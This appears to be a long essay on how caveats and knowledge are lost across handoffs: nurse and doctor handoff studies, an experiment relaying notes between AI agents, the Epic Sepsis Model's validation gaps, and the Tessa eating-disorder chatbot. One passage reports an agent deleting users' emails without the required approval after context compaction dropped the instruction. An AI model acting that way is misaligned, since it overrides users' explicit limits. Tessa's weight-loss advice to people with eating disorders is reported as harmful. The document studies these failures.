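In *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, Osman Ahmed, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) observed 105 handoffs at a hospital in Khartoum. After training, doctors mentioned how ill the patient was in 86% of handoffs, up from 40%. The researchers drew no conclusion about safety because they had not counted errors.

Process outcomes are still worth collecting, especially for detecting failure. If doctors hand over no better after a course, the course can hardly have made patients safer through better handoffs. Likewise, if operators can't restate an AI system's main failure modes after a briefing, the briefing can hardly have made the system safer by informing them of those failures. If they can, the developer knows that the information arrived, but somebody still has to count what goes wrong when the operators use the system.

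Studies that measure patient outcomes often don't check whether staff used the handoff method they were taught. McCarthy and colleagues describe a review of 28 controlled studies of SBAR training. Ten measured patient outcomes, but none of those ten also measured whether staff communicated more clearly or followed the method. When patients did no better, the researchers could not tell whether SBAR had failed or staff had not used it.

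## Experiments that count what survives repeated handoffs

Hospital trials can rarely show which facts were lost between one doctor and the next, because nobody has a complete list of what the first doctor knew. In a simulation, researchers write that list themselves, so they can count the facts that remain after each handoff.

### Twelve fictional patients

Pothier and colleagues (2005) invented 12 patients and had nurses hand them over five times in a row. In one version the nurses only talked, in another they talked and took notes, and in the third they talked and passed on a printed sheet of patient details. *Handoffs* (2008), a chapter in an AHRQ handbook for nurses, gives the results. Bhabra and colleagues (2007), in *An experimental comparison of handover methods*, tested the same three methods with doctors.

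| Facts left after five handoffs | Nurses | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech alone | none | 2.5% |
| Speech and notes | 31% | 85.5% |
| Speech and a printed sheet | at least 96% | 99% |

The nurses who only talked also introduced incorrect details, which never happened with notes or a sheet.

Both experiments were small. A chain of five handoffs needs only six people, and if the same six hand over all 12 patients, one careless note-taker can spoil the results for all of them. That may be why notes preserved 31% of the facts in one experiment and 85.5% in the other. The ranking of the three methods is credible, but the percentages are a poor guide to what would happen elsewhere.

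The nurses who took notes seem to have lost the most facts at the first handoff. They retained between 31% and 58% of the facts over the five handoffs. If 58% remained after the first, they lost 42% there and about 15% of the remainder at each later handoff. Apparently, once somebody has written a fact down, the next person can copy it fairly well.

The printed sheet had a built-in advantage because it contained the facts from the beginning. The patients were also fictional, so their conditions didn't change and the sheet never needed updating. On a real ward somebody has to keep the sheet up to date, and *Handoffs* cites a study that found errors in 67% of doctors' sign-out sheets, including missing allergies and wrong medications. A chain of handoffs can preserve those errors along with everything else on the sheet.

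### Senders who think the message got through

People who lose information in a handoff often don't notice. For *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication* (2010), Chang, Arora and colleagues interviewed first-year paediatric doctors in Chicago after they had handed over their patients. The doctors going off duty predicted which points about each patient their colleagues would list as important, and the colleagues made their own lists. In 52 interviews about 72 patients, the most important point failed to get across 60% of the time, although the doctors going off duty believed they had communicated it. Both sides rated the handoffs highly.

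The interns handed off their patients under good conditions. According to UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010), they talked for 10 to 15 minutes in a room set aside for the purpose, with more experienced doctors supervising. They could also consult the written handoff during the interviews.

The 60% probably overstates how much information was lost, though, because some of the failures must be disagreements about what was important. A receiver who heard about a new antibiotic but thought a pending scan mattered more would leave the antibiotic off the list, and the researchers would count a failure. But a night doctor who hears a warning and thinks it minor may not act on it, just like one who never heard it.

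Tasks got across 65% of the time and advice about what to do if something happened 69%, compared with 38% for plain facts. An evaluation caveat, such as "we tested it mainly in English", is a plain fact. If the same pattern holds for AI, a developer would do better to replace that caveat with an instruction, such as "if patients write in Malay, have a nurse check every answer". The developer should also ask the operator to repeat the instruction back, because its impression of how the briefing went is a poor guide to what got across.

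### Chains of AI agents

The nurses and doctors in these studies already had the facts they needed to pass on, but a developer may have only partial findings. For example, it may have watched a system fail four times without working out why.

AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks step by step, have this problem all the time. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long task writes a summary of its work and either continues from it or passes it to another agent. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measures how much of what an agent has learned survives the handoff.

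Liu built 56 small text games, or "worlds", with hidden rules. In one of them the agent sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show which settings the dials need by being off, dim, bright or blinking. One button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it if the dials are right and the agent has made one further move first. If the agent takes three moves without completing the operation correctly, everything stops. Four completions win the game. The screen explains none of this, so the agent has to work out which of its actions made the lamps change or the game end.

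Liu scores each attempt, or "life", from 0 to 5 by how far the agent got. Each life starts from a different position, so a list of the right button presses is useless to the next player, but a rule still works. The designer of the dial world fitted all its rules into a 261-character note. Across the worlds, Liu's test model won 0.6% of its lives without such a note and 95.8% with one. So an agent that fails almost certainly lacks knowledge rather than skill.

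Liu then compared four ways of playing eight lives in a row.

| Condition | What the player of each life has | What the writer of each note can read |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Its own full history, as one agent plays all eight lives | No notes |
| Relay | A note of at most 300 characters | The previous note and one life |
| Compaction relay | A note of at most 300 characters | The full record of every life so far |
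| Record relay | The full record of every earlier life | No notes |

All six models learned less in the relay than a single agent did with its memory. The best model, gpt-6-astra, averaged 2.21 marks with no information. In lives five to eight, it averaged 4.57 with memory and 4.12 in the relay, so about 19% of the gain from memory was lost when agents had only the notes. The other models lost between 26% and 48%. After eight agents had played, the chain typically performed about as well as a single agent had after about four lives.

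The loss depended on how hard the world was for the model. In the 13 worlds that gpt-6.1-sol could win within two lives, it lost almost nothing in the relay (0.03 marks). In the 23 that took it more than four lives, or that it never won, it lost 1.01 marks. Weaker models lost most in worlds that were easy for the strongest. A better model will presumably have similar losses on harder problems.

### Summaries of summaries

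Liu used the four conditions to divide the loss into parts. The figures below are in marks and cover the ten worlds where each model lost the most.

| Source of the loss | gpt-6-astra | gpt-6.1-sol | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing each note from the last note | 1.08 | 1.82 | 0.81 |
| Cutting the full record to 300 characters once | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Changing the agent | −0.49 | −0.05 | 0.30 |
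| Total | 1.31 | 2.59 | 2.03 |

Changing the agent did no clear harm, since a new agent with the full record played about as well as one that had played throughout. Writing each note from the full record, at the same length of 300 characters, recovered 82% of the loss for gpt-6-astra and 70% for gpt-6.1-sol. The weaker gpt-5.6-terra recovered only 40%, probably because it is worse at summarising a long record.

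The dial world suggests why this works. Suppose one agent fails with a dial at one setting while a lamp is bright, and the next succeeds at another setting while the lamp is dim. Neither can tell from its own experience that the lamp and the dial are related. The first agent has no reason to mention the lamp in its note, so the second cannot compare the two cases. Someone who could read both records might see the connection.

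The size of the recovery is less certain than the two headline percentages suggest. Liu chose the ten worlds because the relay had done worst there compared with memory. With only three chains per world for these models, some of those bad scores were probably bad luck, and new chains would have done somewhat better anyway. The gpt-6.1-sol result avoids this problem because it covers all 56 worlds. The better-informed notes recovered 0.39 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.64) of the 0.64 marks lost, or about 61%.

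The 82% for gpt-6-astra is also high because it is measured against the memory agent, which newcomers with the full record beat by half a mark for no obvious reason. Measured against those newcomers, the better notes recovered 60% of the shortfall. Repeated summarising was still the largest source of loss for both strong models.

Others had expected something like this. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that when an agent discards the originals, errors grow faster than linearly with the number of summaries, because a mistake in one summary influences the next. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports, mostly from tests of back-and-forth translation, that text becomes more distorted the longer language models pass it along. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends keeping the raw record and rebuilding summaries from it. Jarmak admits to having no comparative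 evidence that this works better, but Liu's experiment now provides some.

### What a better format can do

Liu also had another model grade the notes against the list of each world's rules. When one of gpt-6.1-sol's relay notes had a rule right, the next note also had it right 89% of the time, but when a rule was missing, the next note supplied it only 14% of the time. The chain was better at preserving conclusions than at reaching them, and by the fifth life the notes had levelled off at about half of the rules.

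Asking for better notes did little. In its ten worst worlds, gpt-6.1-sol averaged 1.65 marks with the ordinary request for a note, 1.57 when Liu asked for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, and 1.98 when the writer revised the old note instead of starting again. With 600 characters, the ledger did worse than an ordinary note (1.95 against 2.48). With 1,500 characters, asking the writer to say what it had verified and to record anything it couldn't explain also did worse than an ordinary note (3.49 against 3.83). These are small samples from one model, so the ledger may not really be worse, but there is no sign that it helps much, and its heading for confirmed rules is no use to a writer who hasn't confirmed any.

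Longer notes scored much higher. An ordinary relay note of 1,500 characters scored 3.83, slightly more than the 3.47 for a 300-character note written from the full record. Liu attributes this to the longer note having room for raw observations as well as conclusions. A developer that cannot share its test records could likewise include raw observations in its notes, for example by listing the four prompts on which the system failed and admitting that it doesn't know why.

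Storing information separately can work very well when the information already exists. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, studied instructions that a user gives once and expects an agent to follow for the rest of the session. In one test, they asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and to wait for approval before acting. The agent deleted nothing before it summarised its history, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction.

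Across a larger set of tests, summaries preserved an average of 17% of such instructions. Wang and colleagues then had a small model copy each instruction onto a list outside the summary, which preserved more than 90%. Telling the summariser to keep the instructions preserved under 40% in long chat sessions.

They tested single summaries, not a chain, but the result limits what we can conclude from Liu's failed ledger. A limit on intended use resembles the instruction about emails because the developer has already decided on it and only needs to keep it intact. Each company in the chain could copy it word for word into its own documents. An unexplained failure is more like the lamp and the dial, and the next company needs the observations themselves.

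### People in the same position

Liu modelled the experiment on one with people, who did better. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (2021), Tessler, Madeano and colleagues had ten chains of eight people play unfamiliar video games. Each person had two lives per game and then left a message for the next player. The chains reached about the same level as individuals with unlimited lives, in about the same number of lives.

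This doesn't show that people are better than AI agents at handoffs. Liu's agents faced a new starting position every time, and many of the worlds took several lives to understand. The human players edited an existing message, whose median length grew from two sentences in the first generation to six in the eighth, and they earned a bonus if the next player did well. When one player did badly, the old message often survived and the chain recovered. Nobody has yet tested people in Liu's worlds, although Liu has built a version they could play.

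### Interrupted coding tasks

The worlds are artificial, but KC and Budathoki (2026) studied more ordinary work in *Handoff Debt*. They interrupted an AI agent at 181 points while it was fixing 75 real software problems, and had other agents take over. Every successor received the half-finished code. Some received nothing else, and others also got the full log of the first agent's work, a free-form summary, or a structured note with fixed headings such as changed files, observed failures, remaining uncertainty and recommended next action.

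With any of the three kinds of information, successors needed 20% to 59% fewer steps. Their success rate improved less. The full log raised it by 6 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model that took over. The two kinds of note raised it by 1 to 11 points, and the gain was statistically significant for only one of the three models.

Structured notes were no better overall than free-form ones. In one case, only the structured note led to a solution, because it identified the bug, the relevant test and the first agent's doubts about its own fix. In another, the free-form summary succeeded and the structured note failed, because the structured note left unclear whether the earlier tests had passed. Which format works better seems to depend on whether the most important fact fits under one of the structured note's headings.

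At 61 of the interruptions, the first agent had already solved the problem, so the successor only had to leave the code alone. The model Devstral ended with a working solution in 77% of these cases when it had only the code, and in 98% when it had a free-form summary. This difference accounts for 13 of the 17 extra successes it had overall with the summary. Similarly, an operator who doesn't know why a safeguard is there could remove it.

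KC and Budathoki studied only one handoff at a time, and the successors knew what problem they had to solve, so the study can't confirm Liu's finding about repeated summaries. Like Liu, however, they found that the full record tended to help most and that fixed headings did not reliably improve on plain prose.

### From agents to companies

A software company that writes its product documentation from a laboratory's model card is in much the same position as an agent in Liu's relay. So is anyone who documents a model adapted from somebody else's adaptation. The company could ask for the laboratory's test results and write from those, but it would still need the skill to interpret them, as the poor recovery of gpt-5.6-terra suggests.

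Liu does not claim that the size of the loss carries over to real work. Each world has five to eight rules, all of them known. No one has a complete list of a medical chatbot's dangers, so no one can calculate what share of them a model card leaves out. Liu has not released the code, which makes the experiment harder to repeat.

The differences between companies and agents matter even more. An agent can read the full record of seven lives before it plays, but a hospital manager will not read thousands of test transcripts. The agents in these experiments passed on a task, so the receiver had the same goal as the sender, whereas a company passes on a product, often to a customer who will use it for a different purpose. The company may also have commercial or legal reasons to withhold the record.

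## A sepsis alert in American hospitals: lost evaluation caveats

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite estimates of 1.7 million adult hospital stays with sepsis a year in the United States and a 4% rise in mortality for each hour that treatment is delayed. The early signs are easy to confuse with those of other illnesses, so hospitals want early warning.

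Epic Systems, a leading American supplier of hospital record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. It is a formula that turns information in the patient's record into a score from 0 to 100, which the software recalculates every 15 minutes. When the score passes a threshold, the software can alert a nurse or doctor. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

These hospitals received the model inside software they already used. Epic also gave customers a "model brief". *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues, 2022) compares this document to the leaflet in a packet of medicine.

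### The test at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model's scores for 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis during 2,552 of those stays, or 7%.

The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and a coin flip has 0.5. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic's documentation gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC at Michigan was 0.63.

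The number of alerts a ward can expect depends on the alert threshold, so it can't be worked out from an AUC alone. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 33% of the patients who had sepsis (its sensitivity) and missed the other 1,709. Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis (its positive predictive value).

| Per 1,000 hospital stays (rounded) | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
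| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 774 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the 22 patients in the top left cell. Only about five per 1,000 had sepsis, triggered an alert and did not get antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients to find one of those five.

Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic objected to the study, saying the researchers had picked a low threshold in a hypothetical configuration. The objection is reasonable for false alarms, which a higher threshold would have reduced. But a higher threshold cannot catch more sepsis patients, and at 6 the model already missed two-thirds of them. The AUC also covers all possible thresholds, so the choice of 6 cannot explain why it was so far below Epic's range.

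### Four caveats behind the gap

A better explanation is that Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to a hospital or its patients. The Michigan team counted cases that either met federal surveillance criteria or had diagnosis codes accompanied by signs of inflammation and organ damage within a few hours of each other.

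Dutta and colleagues later showed that the model's measured performance depends on how sepsis is defined. They compared the same scores, from a newer version of the model, with three established definitions of sepsis across 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals. Under the three definitions, 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 visits involved sepsis, and the AUC was 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94, respectively.

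Epic did write this caveat down. Lu and colleagues read 12 of Epic's briefs in March 2021, including the one for sepsis, and all 12 defined the outcome that the model predicts. Customers could therefore look up the definition. This was harder for outsiders, because Epic's copyright prevented Lu and colleagues from publishing the passages they had assessed. But a customer who read the definition would still have had to know that a different definition could change the result.

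The second caveat is that Epic dated the onset of sepsis from when clinicians recognised it. The test therefore counts a high score shortly before a doctor acts as a success, even if the doctor is already worried, and it provides little information about patients whose sepsis doctors overlooked. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found a median lead time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments, so at least half of the lead times measured gave no advance warning. Sensitivity there was 14.7%. It is less clear that Epic had explained this caveat to its customers. Lu and colleagues gave credit for a defined outcome, but a brief can define sepsis without stating that onset is dated from when a doctor recognises it.

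Including antibiotics among the model's inputs made the timing problem worse. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, and the model appears to have detected sepsis that the doctor already suspected. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 patients in which the model looked accurate once doctors had begun tests or treatment, and so already suspected sepsis. Patel and colleagues list that study's AUC as 0.62.

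A customer may have been able to find out that antibiotics were an input, but probably not how much they mattered. Only one of the 12 briefs gave the weights of a model's inputs.

Finally, hospitals have different patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports on a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. Patel and colleagues obtained results for each hospital, with AUCs ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. The AUC was lowest at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common, at 12% of patients, and highest at the two where it was rarest, at under 5%. Hospitals with a lot of sepsis often treat more complicated patients, whose test results can be abnormal for many reasons.

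All nine results were below Epic's range, which came from three sites. The briefs described where Epic's data came from, but only four of the 12 reported a test on data from elsewhere. For most hospitals, this caveat was lost at the first of the six steps, because nobody had measured the model's accuracy there.

### An audit of Epic's briefs

Lu and colleagues compared Epic's briefs with what experts think such documents should contain. They combined 15 published reporting guidelines into a list of 220 items and had four reviewers check each brief against it. The median brief reported 39% of the items that applied to it, with a range of 31% to 47%.

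| Item | Share of the 12 briefs that reported it |
|---|---|
| Outcome that the model predicts | 100% |
| How clinicians should use the model | 100% |
| AUC | 100% |
| Positive predictive value | 67% |
| Sensitivity | 42% |
| Test on outside data | 33% |
| Accuracy for separate groups of patients | 33% |
| Margin of error for the accuracy figures | 0% |

Epic's briefs explained the models' intended uses well but gave too few of the evaluation caveats that show how far to trust a model. Although every brief gave an AUC, many left out the figures a hospital would need to estimate its missed cases and false alarms.

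The sepsis brief covered 71% of the applicable items in a guideline for short labels aimed at clinicians, 47% of those in the original model card proposal, and 15% of those in a checklist that focuses on testing and monitoring a system in use.

The 39% is easy to misread. Lu and colleagues warn that the items are not equally important, and no hospital would want a document that covered all 220. But they also told the reviewers to give Epic the benefit of the doubt, so a brief got credit for describing how to test a model in a new setting even if it only told the customer to contact a support representative.

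The audit had some effect. After talking with Lu and colleagues about a draft of their article, Epic's data scientists added margins of error and an account of how the models handle missing data. The federal disclosure rule for such tools came later.

### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a redesigned model that uses a more flexible kind of formula and a clinical definition of sepsis. A hospital can retrain it on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 227,091 visits to four health systems, all of which had retrained it.

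The new model did better than the old one at every site. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, while the old model's was between 0.65 and 0.84 for the same patients. Epic's own figure for the new model was 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's claim held up. (The researchers cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees as their source for that figure, which is not much use to other hospitals.)

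False alarms were still a problem. Wong, Currey and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model would detect 60% of sepsis cases. The counts below are derived from their results.

| Per 1,000 visits | Score needed for an alert | Sepsis patients flagged | Sepsis patients missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 25 | 16 | about 160 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 39 | 26 | about 110 |
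| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 21 | 14 | about 60 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 11 | 7 | about 40 |

Michigan would have had about as many false alarms per 1,000 as in the first study, but would have caught a much larger share of its sepsis patients. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently and the second also included emergency patients who went home.

The thresholds in the table are probably the best argument for local testing. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed more sepsis patients than it planned to, and if Emory had copied Michigan's, it would have had more false alarms. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), Epic suggests starting at 25 and leaves each hospital to set its own threshold after a local test. That is sound advice, but a hospital that skips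 the test has only Epic's suggested starting threshold to use.

One caveat did reach the researchers. Epic recommends ignoring scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, because they vary too much. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. Hospitals evidently differ in how fast they can run the test. If the model catches 60% of the remaining cases at Michigan, it catches at most 42% of all sepsis cases there. A hospital manager who saw only the AUC would not know that any cases had been left out.

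Dutta and colleagues found another reason to be careful with a single figure. They ran the new model for more than five months, recording its scores without showing them to clinicians. The AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Two-thirds of visits were by emergency patients who went home, and hardly any of them had sepsis, so low scores for people who were obviously not very ill could raise the overall AUC. A similar effect may explain part of the high AUC at MetroHealth, where the median visit lasted about five hours.

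The new model seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. At Mass General Brigham, its AUC didn't fall when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures. It did drop to 0.75 for scores from before the first lactate test, another sign that a doctor suspects sepsis. At the four other health systems, the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, for scores from before any of these orders.

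None of this shows that the model saves lives. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths. They also think the alerts may have prompted some of the tests and treatments they used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the new version and more than 100 still used the original. Some of them may have good reason to keep the original, since it reached an AUC of 0.84 at one of the four sites. But a hospital can only know whether the model performs that well on its own patients if it has checked.

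### How many hospitals check

The newest survey figures on local testing are from 2024. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of American hospitals used predictive models in their record software. Of those, 82% had local accuracy tests for at least some of their models, and 71% had them for most or all. Another 15% didn't know. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) describes a later survey, which covers the use of these tools in 2025 but not their testing. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 74% got at least some of it from the company that makes their record software.

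Hospitals' testing of their predictive AI models may have increased less since 2023 than the headlines suggest. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* put the share of hospitals doing so in 2023 at 61%, which makes the later figure of 82% look like a big jump. But Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues put the 2023 share at 80% when they include hospitals that had tested only some of their models, and at 63% when they don't. The fair comparisons are 80% with 82% if those hospitals are included, and 63% with 71% if they aren't.

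Testing also varied widely between hospitals. Of those that belong to a larger system, 76% had tests of most or all of their models, compared with 41% of independent hospitals.

Even 82% probably overstates the share of hospitals that have done what Michigan did. The survey asked what share of models "have been evaluated using data from your hospital or health system". A small hospital could count a model as evaluated because a larger one in the same system had tested it, even though the studies above found big differences between hospitals. The survey didn't ask who did the test, whether it came before the model went live, or whether anyone changed anything afterwards. About half of the hospitals did not respond. The researchers weighted the answers to allow for this, but hospitals that pay attention to their models may still have been more willing to answer.

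### Better documents or local tests

A better brief would have helped with the first version. Without any new research, Epic could have disclosed that it had defined sepsis by billing codes, that it had counted from the time doctors recognised the illness, and that an order for antibiotics raised the score. A doctor who read these three facts would have had good reason to doubt the AUC. The brief would also have brought them to independent hospitals, many of which don't test the model themselves. None of these studies measured how many hospital staff read the briefs, so it is unclear whether anyone would have read the disclosures.

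But no hospital could have learned from a brief how accurate the model would be for its own patients. Epic's figure for the second version was about right, yet the four health systems still needed very different thresholds, and Michigan and Emory would have had to find theirs even with a perfectly honest brief.

A local test, in turn, depends on the documents. A hospital that checked the first version against its billing codes, and included scores from after treatment had started, might well have got a result close to Epic's and concluded that the model performed well. To avoid this mistake, it would have needed to know how the model worked and what Epic had counted as a success. The rule about the first hour also came from Epic, and a hospital that didn't know it would misjudge the new model.

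Small hospitals may have enough patients for a useful test. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had only 102 sepsis cases between them, enough to place the AUC between 0.86 and 0.92. But they are part of a large system with its own researchers. An independent hospital would need somebody to do the analysis. Epic could make that much easier by supplying a ready-made test with the model. The test would include the definition of sepsis, the scores to leave out, and a table of missed cases and false alarms for each threshold.

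## The Tessa eating-disorder chatbot: a change made after the handoff

Epic's figures for its first sepsis model were a poor guide from the start. By contrast, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, had correct information about Tessa, its chatbot, until the company that ran the chatbot changed how it worked.

Tessa grew out of Student Bodies, an online course that researchers at Stanford, Washington University in St. Louis and elsewhere developed for young women at risk of an eating disorder. The course worked better when a human moderator guided people through it, but hiring enough moderators to reach large numbers of people was too expensive. With funding from NEDA, the researchers rewrote the course as eight short conversations and ran them on a chatbot platform from X2AI, a company later renamed Cass. NEDA offered Tessa on its website from February 2022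 and withdrew it on 30 May 2023, after it gave people weight-loss tips.

### The scripted version and its trial

The original Tessa chose its replies from a list that the researchers had written, and a prewritten reply could be badly wrong for what a user had said. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, and one answered, "When I was underweight and could see my bones". Tessa replied that it was awesome to recognise a moment of confidence.

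Every month for six months, seven of the researchers read transcripts, which contained 52,129 comments from 2,409 users in all, and the team replaced many of the cheerful replies with neutral ones. The reading took at most 60 hours in total. The team also found that changes cause new faults. After it added a reminder for people who hadn't entered an ID, some users could no longer unsubscribe. Chan and colleagues therefore advise developers to log every change and to keep reading transcripts even when a program is finished. They published this advice a month before NEDA launched Tessa.

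*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a randomised trial of Tessa in 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. According to The Hospitalist (2022), 352 used the chatbot and 348 went on a waiting list. After six months, concern about weight and shape had fallen by 0.19 standard deviations more in the Tessa group, a small effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of the women with Tessa did better than the average woman on the waiting list. The odds of staying free of a clinical eating disorder were 2.13 times as high with Tessa (95% interval 1.26 to 3.59).

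Tessa made no significant difference to depression, anxiety or how far the women had adopted thinness as an ideal. An improvement in general eating-disorder symptoms at three months was no longer significant at six. Evelyn Attia, a psychiatrist on NEDA's research advisory council, told The Hospitalist that a waiting-list comparison can't show how Tessa compares with other treatments. Still, NEDA had good reason to offer a cheap program with a small benefit.

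### The upgrade

Later in 2022, Cass added generative AI, which composes new answers instead of choosing prewritten ones. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, confirmed the change to The Wall Street Journal (*How a Chatbot Went Rogue*, 2023). In Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), he calls it a "systems upgrade" that included an "enhanced question and answer feature".

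In May 2023, news that NEDA was closing its telephone helpline drew many people to Tessa. One was Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood. She asked how Tessa supported people with eating disorders, and it soon advised her to lose one to two pounds a week and to eat 500 to 1,000 calories a day less than she burned. A psychologist who tried it got the same weekly target. NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent the organization her screenshots.

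Cass judged that about 25 of the 25,000 messages exchanged over that holiday weekend were unhealthy, according to The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023). That is 0.1% of messages, but the share of people affected was probably higher. In the researchers' transcripts, each user and Tessa exchanged about 65 messages. At that rate, 25,000 messages would represent about 380 people, and up to one in 15 could have received an unhealthy one. (The weekend's visitors may have had shorter conversations, which would lower the share.)

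### What each side said about the change

Rauws says that NEDA's contract covered the upgrade. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, told Michigan Public that nobody had informed NEDA of the changes and that it "would not have approved them". In TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, she describes an arrangement with "zero opportunity for generative programming".

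None of these reports quotes the contract. Both sides could be right if its wording broadly allowed Cass to upgrade its platform and NEDA never imagined that an upgrade could include this change. NEDA paid nothing for the service, so it may have had little power to demand stricter terms. In his published remarks, Rauws defends the change by citing the contract but doesn't say that Cass told NEDA about the change.

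NEDA's other statements suggest that it really didn't know. Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong* reports that NEDA's head of communications had assured the publication that Tessa "can't go off script". Even after the withdrawal, Thompson still called it a "closed product" in an email to VentureBeat. The researchers seem to have known no more. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who had helped lead the original team but was no longer involved, says in WIRED's *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice* (2023) that she doesn't know how the dieting advice got into Tessa.

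Cass's first statements didn't clear this up. Thompson quoted Rauws as saying that his company was still trying to find out how "a closed system" had produced such content. When The Wall Street Journal first asked him about generative features, he said that some of Cass's chatbots had them but didn't say whether Tessa did.

The two sides also disagree about earlier warnings. In October 2022, the director of another eating-disorder charity reported that Tessa had told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. Rauws says this reply was prewritten, but Fitzsimmons-Craft says her team didn't write it. If both are right, someone had already added to the script after the researchers wrote it, and NEDA had reason to ask what else was new. Rauws also says that in early 2023 NEDA reported an answer from the generative feature and that Cass dealt with it at once. Thompson says she doesn't know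 which incident he means.

### Why the trial result did not carry over

The chatbot tested in the trial often didn't answer the women's questions. One of its stock replies was "I'm still learning so I don't have a good answer for that yet". Users found this frustrating, but it could also prevent harmful answers, such as a diet plan in reply to a question about losing weight. The new feature was meant to answer questions the old version didn't, so it removed this safeguard along with the weakness. The trial couldn't measure how often the new answers would be harmful, because the version it tested couldn't produce them.

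Rauws said that the feature drew only on authoritative sources and that its answers came with disclaimers. Neither precaution deals with the problem. Doctors told The Wall Street Journal that losing one to two pounds a week can be generally safe for people who need to lose weight for their health. The same target is bad advice for someone with anorexia, but an authoritative source on weight loss could easily include it, so Tessa needed a rule based on who was asking.

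The trial wouldn't have covered Maxwell anyway, since it enrolled women at risk of an eating disorder rather than women who had one. Reports differ on whether NEDA kept to that limit. The Wall Street Journal says NEDA didn't offer Tessa to people it judged to have an eating disorder, but The Hospitalist reported before the launch on a plan to include people who screened positive for one.

*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because even the original contained a proprietary AI algorithm. Chan and colleagues themselves call it a hybrid. But that algorithm judged whether a user's message was positive or negative so that Tessa could pick a suitable prewritten reply, and it couldn't compose advice. The distinction matters to anyone describing an upgrade to an operator, because "Tessa uses AI" was true before this upgrade as well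 as after it.

### What a change notice would have to contain

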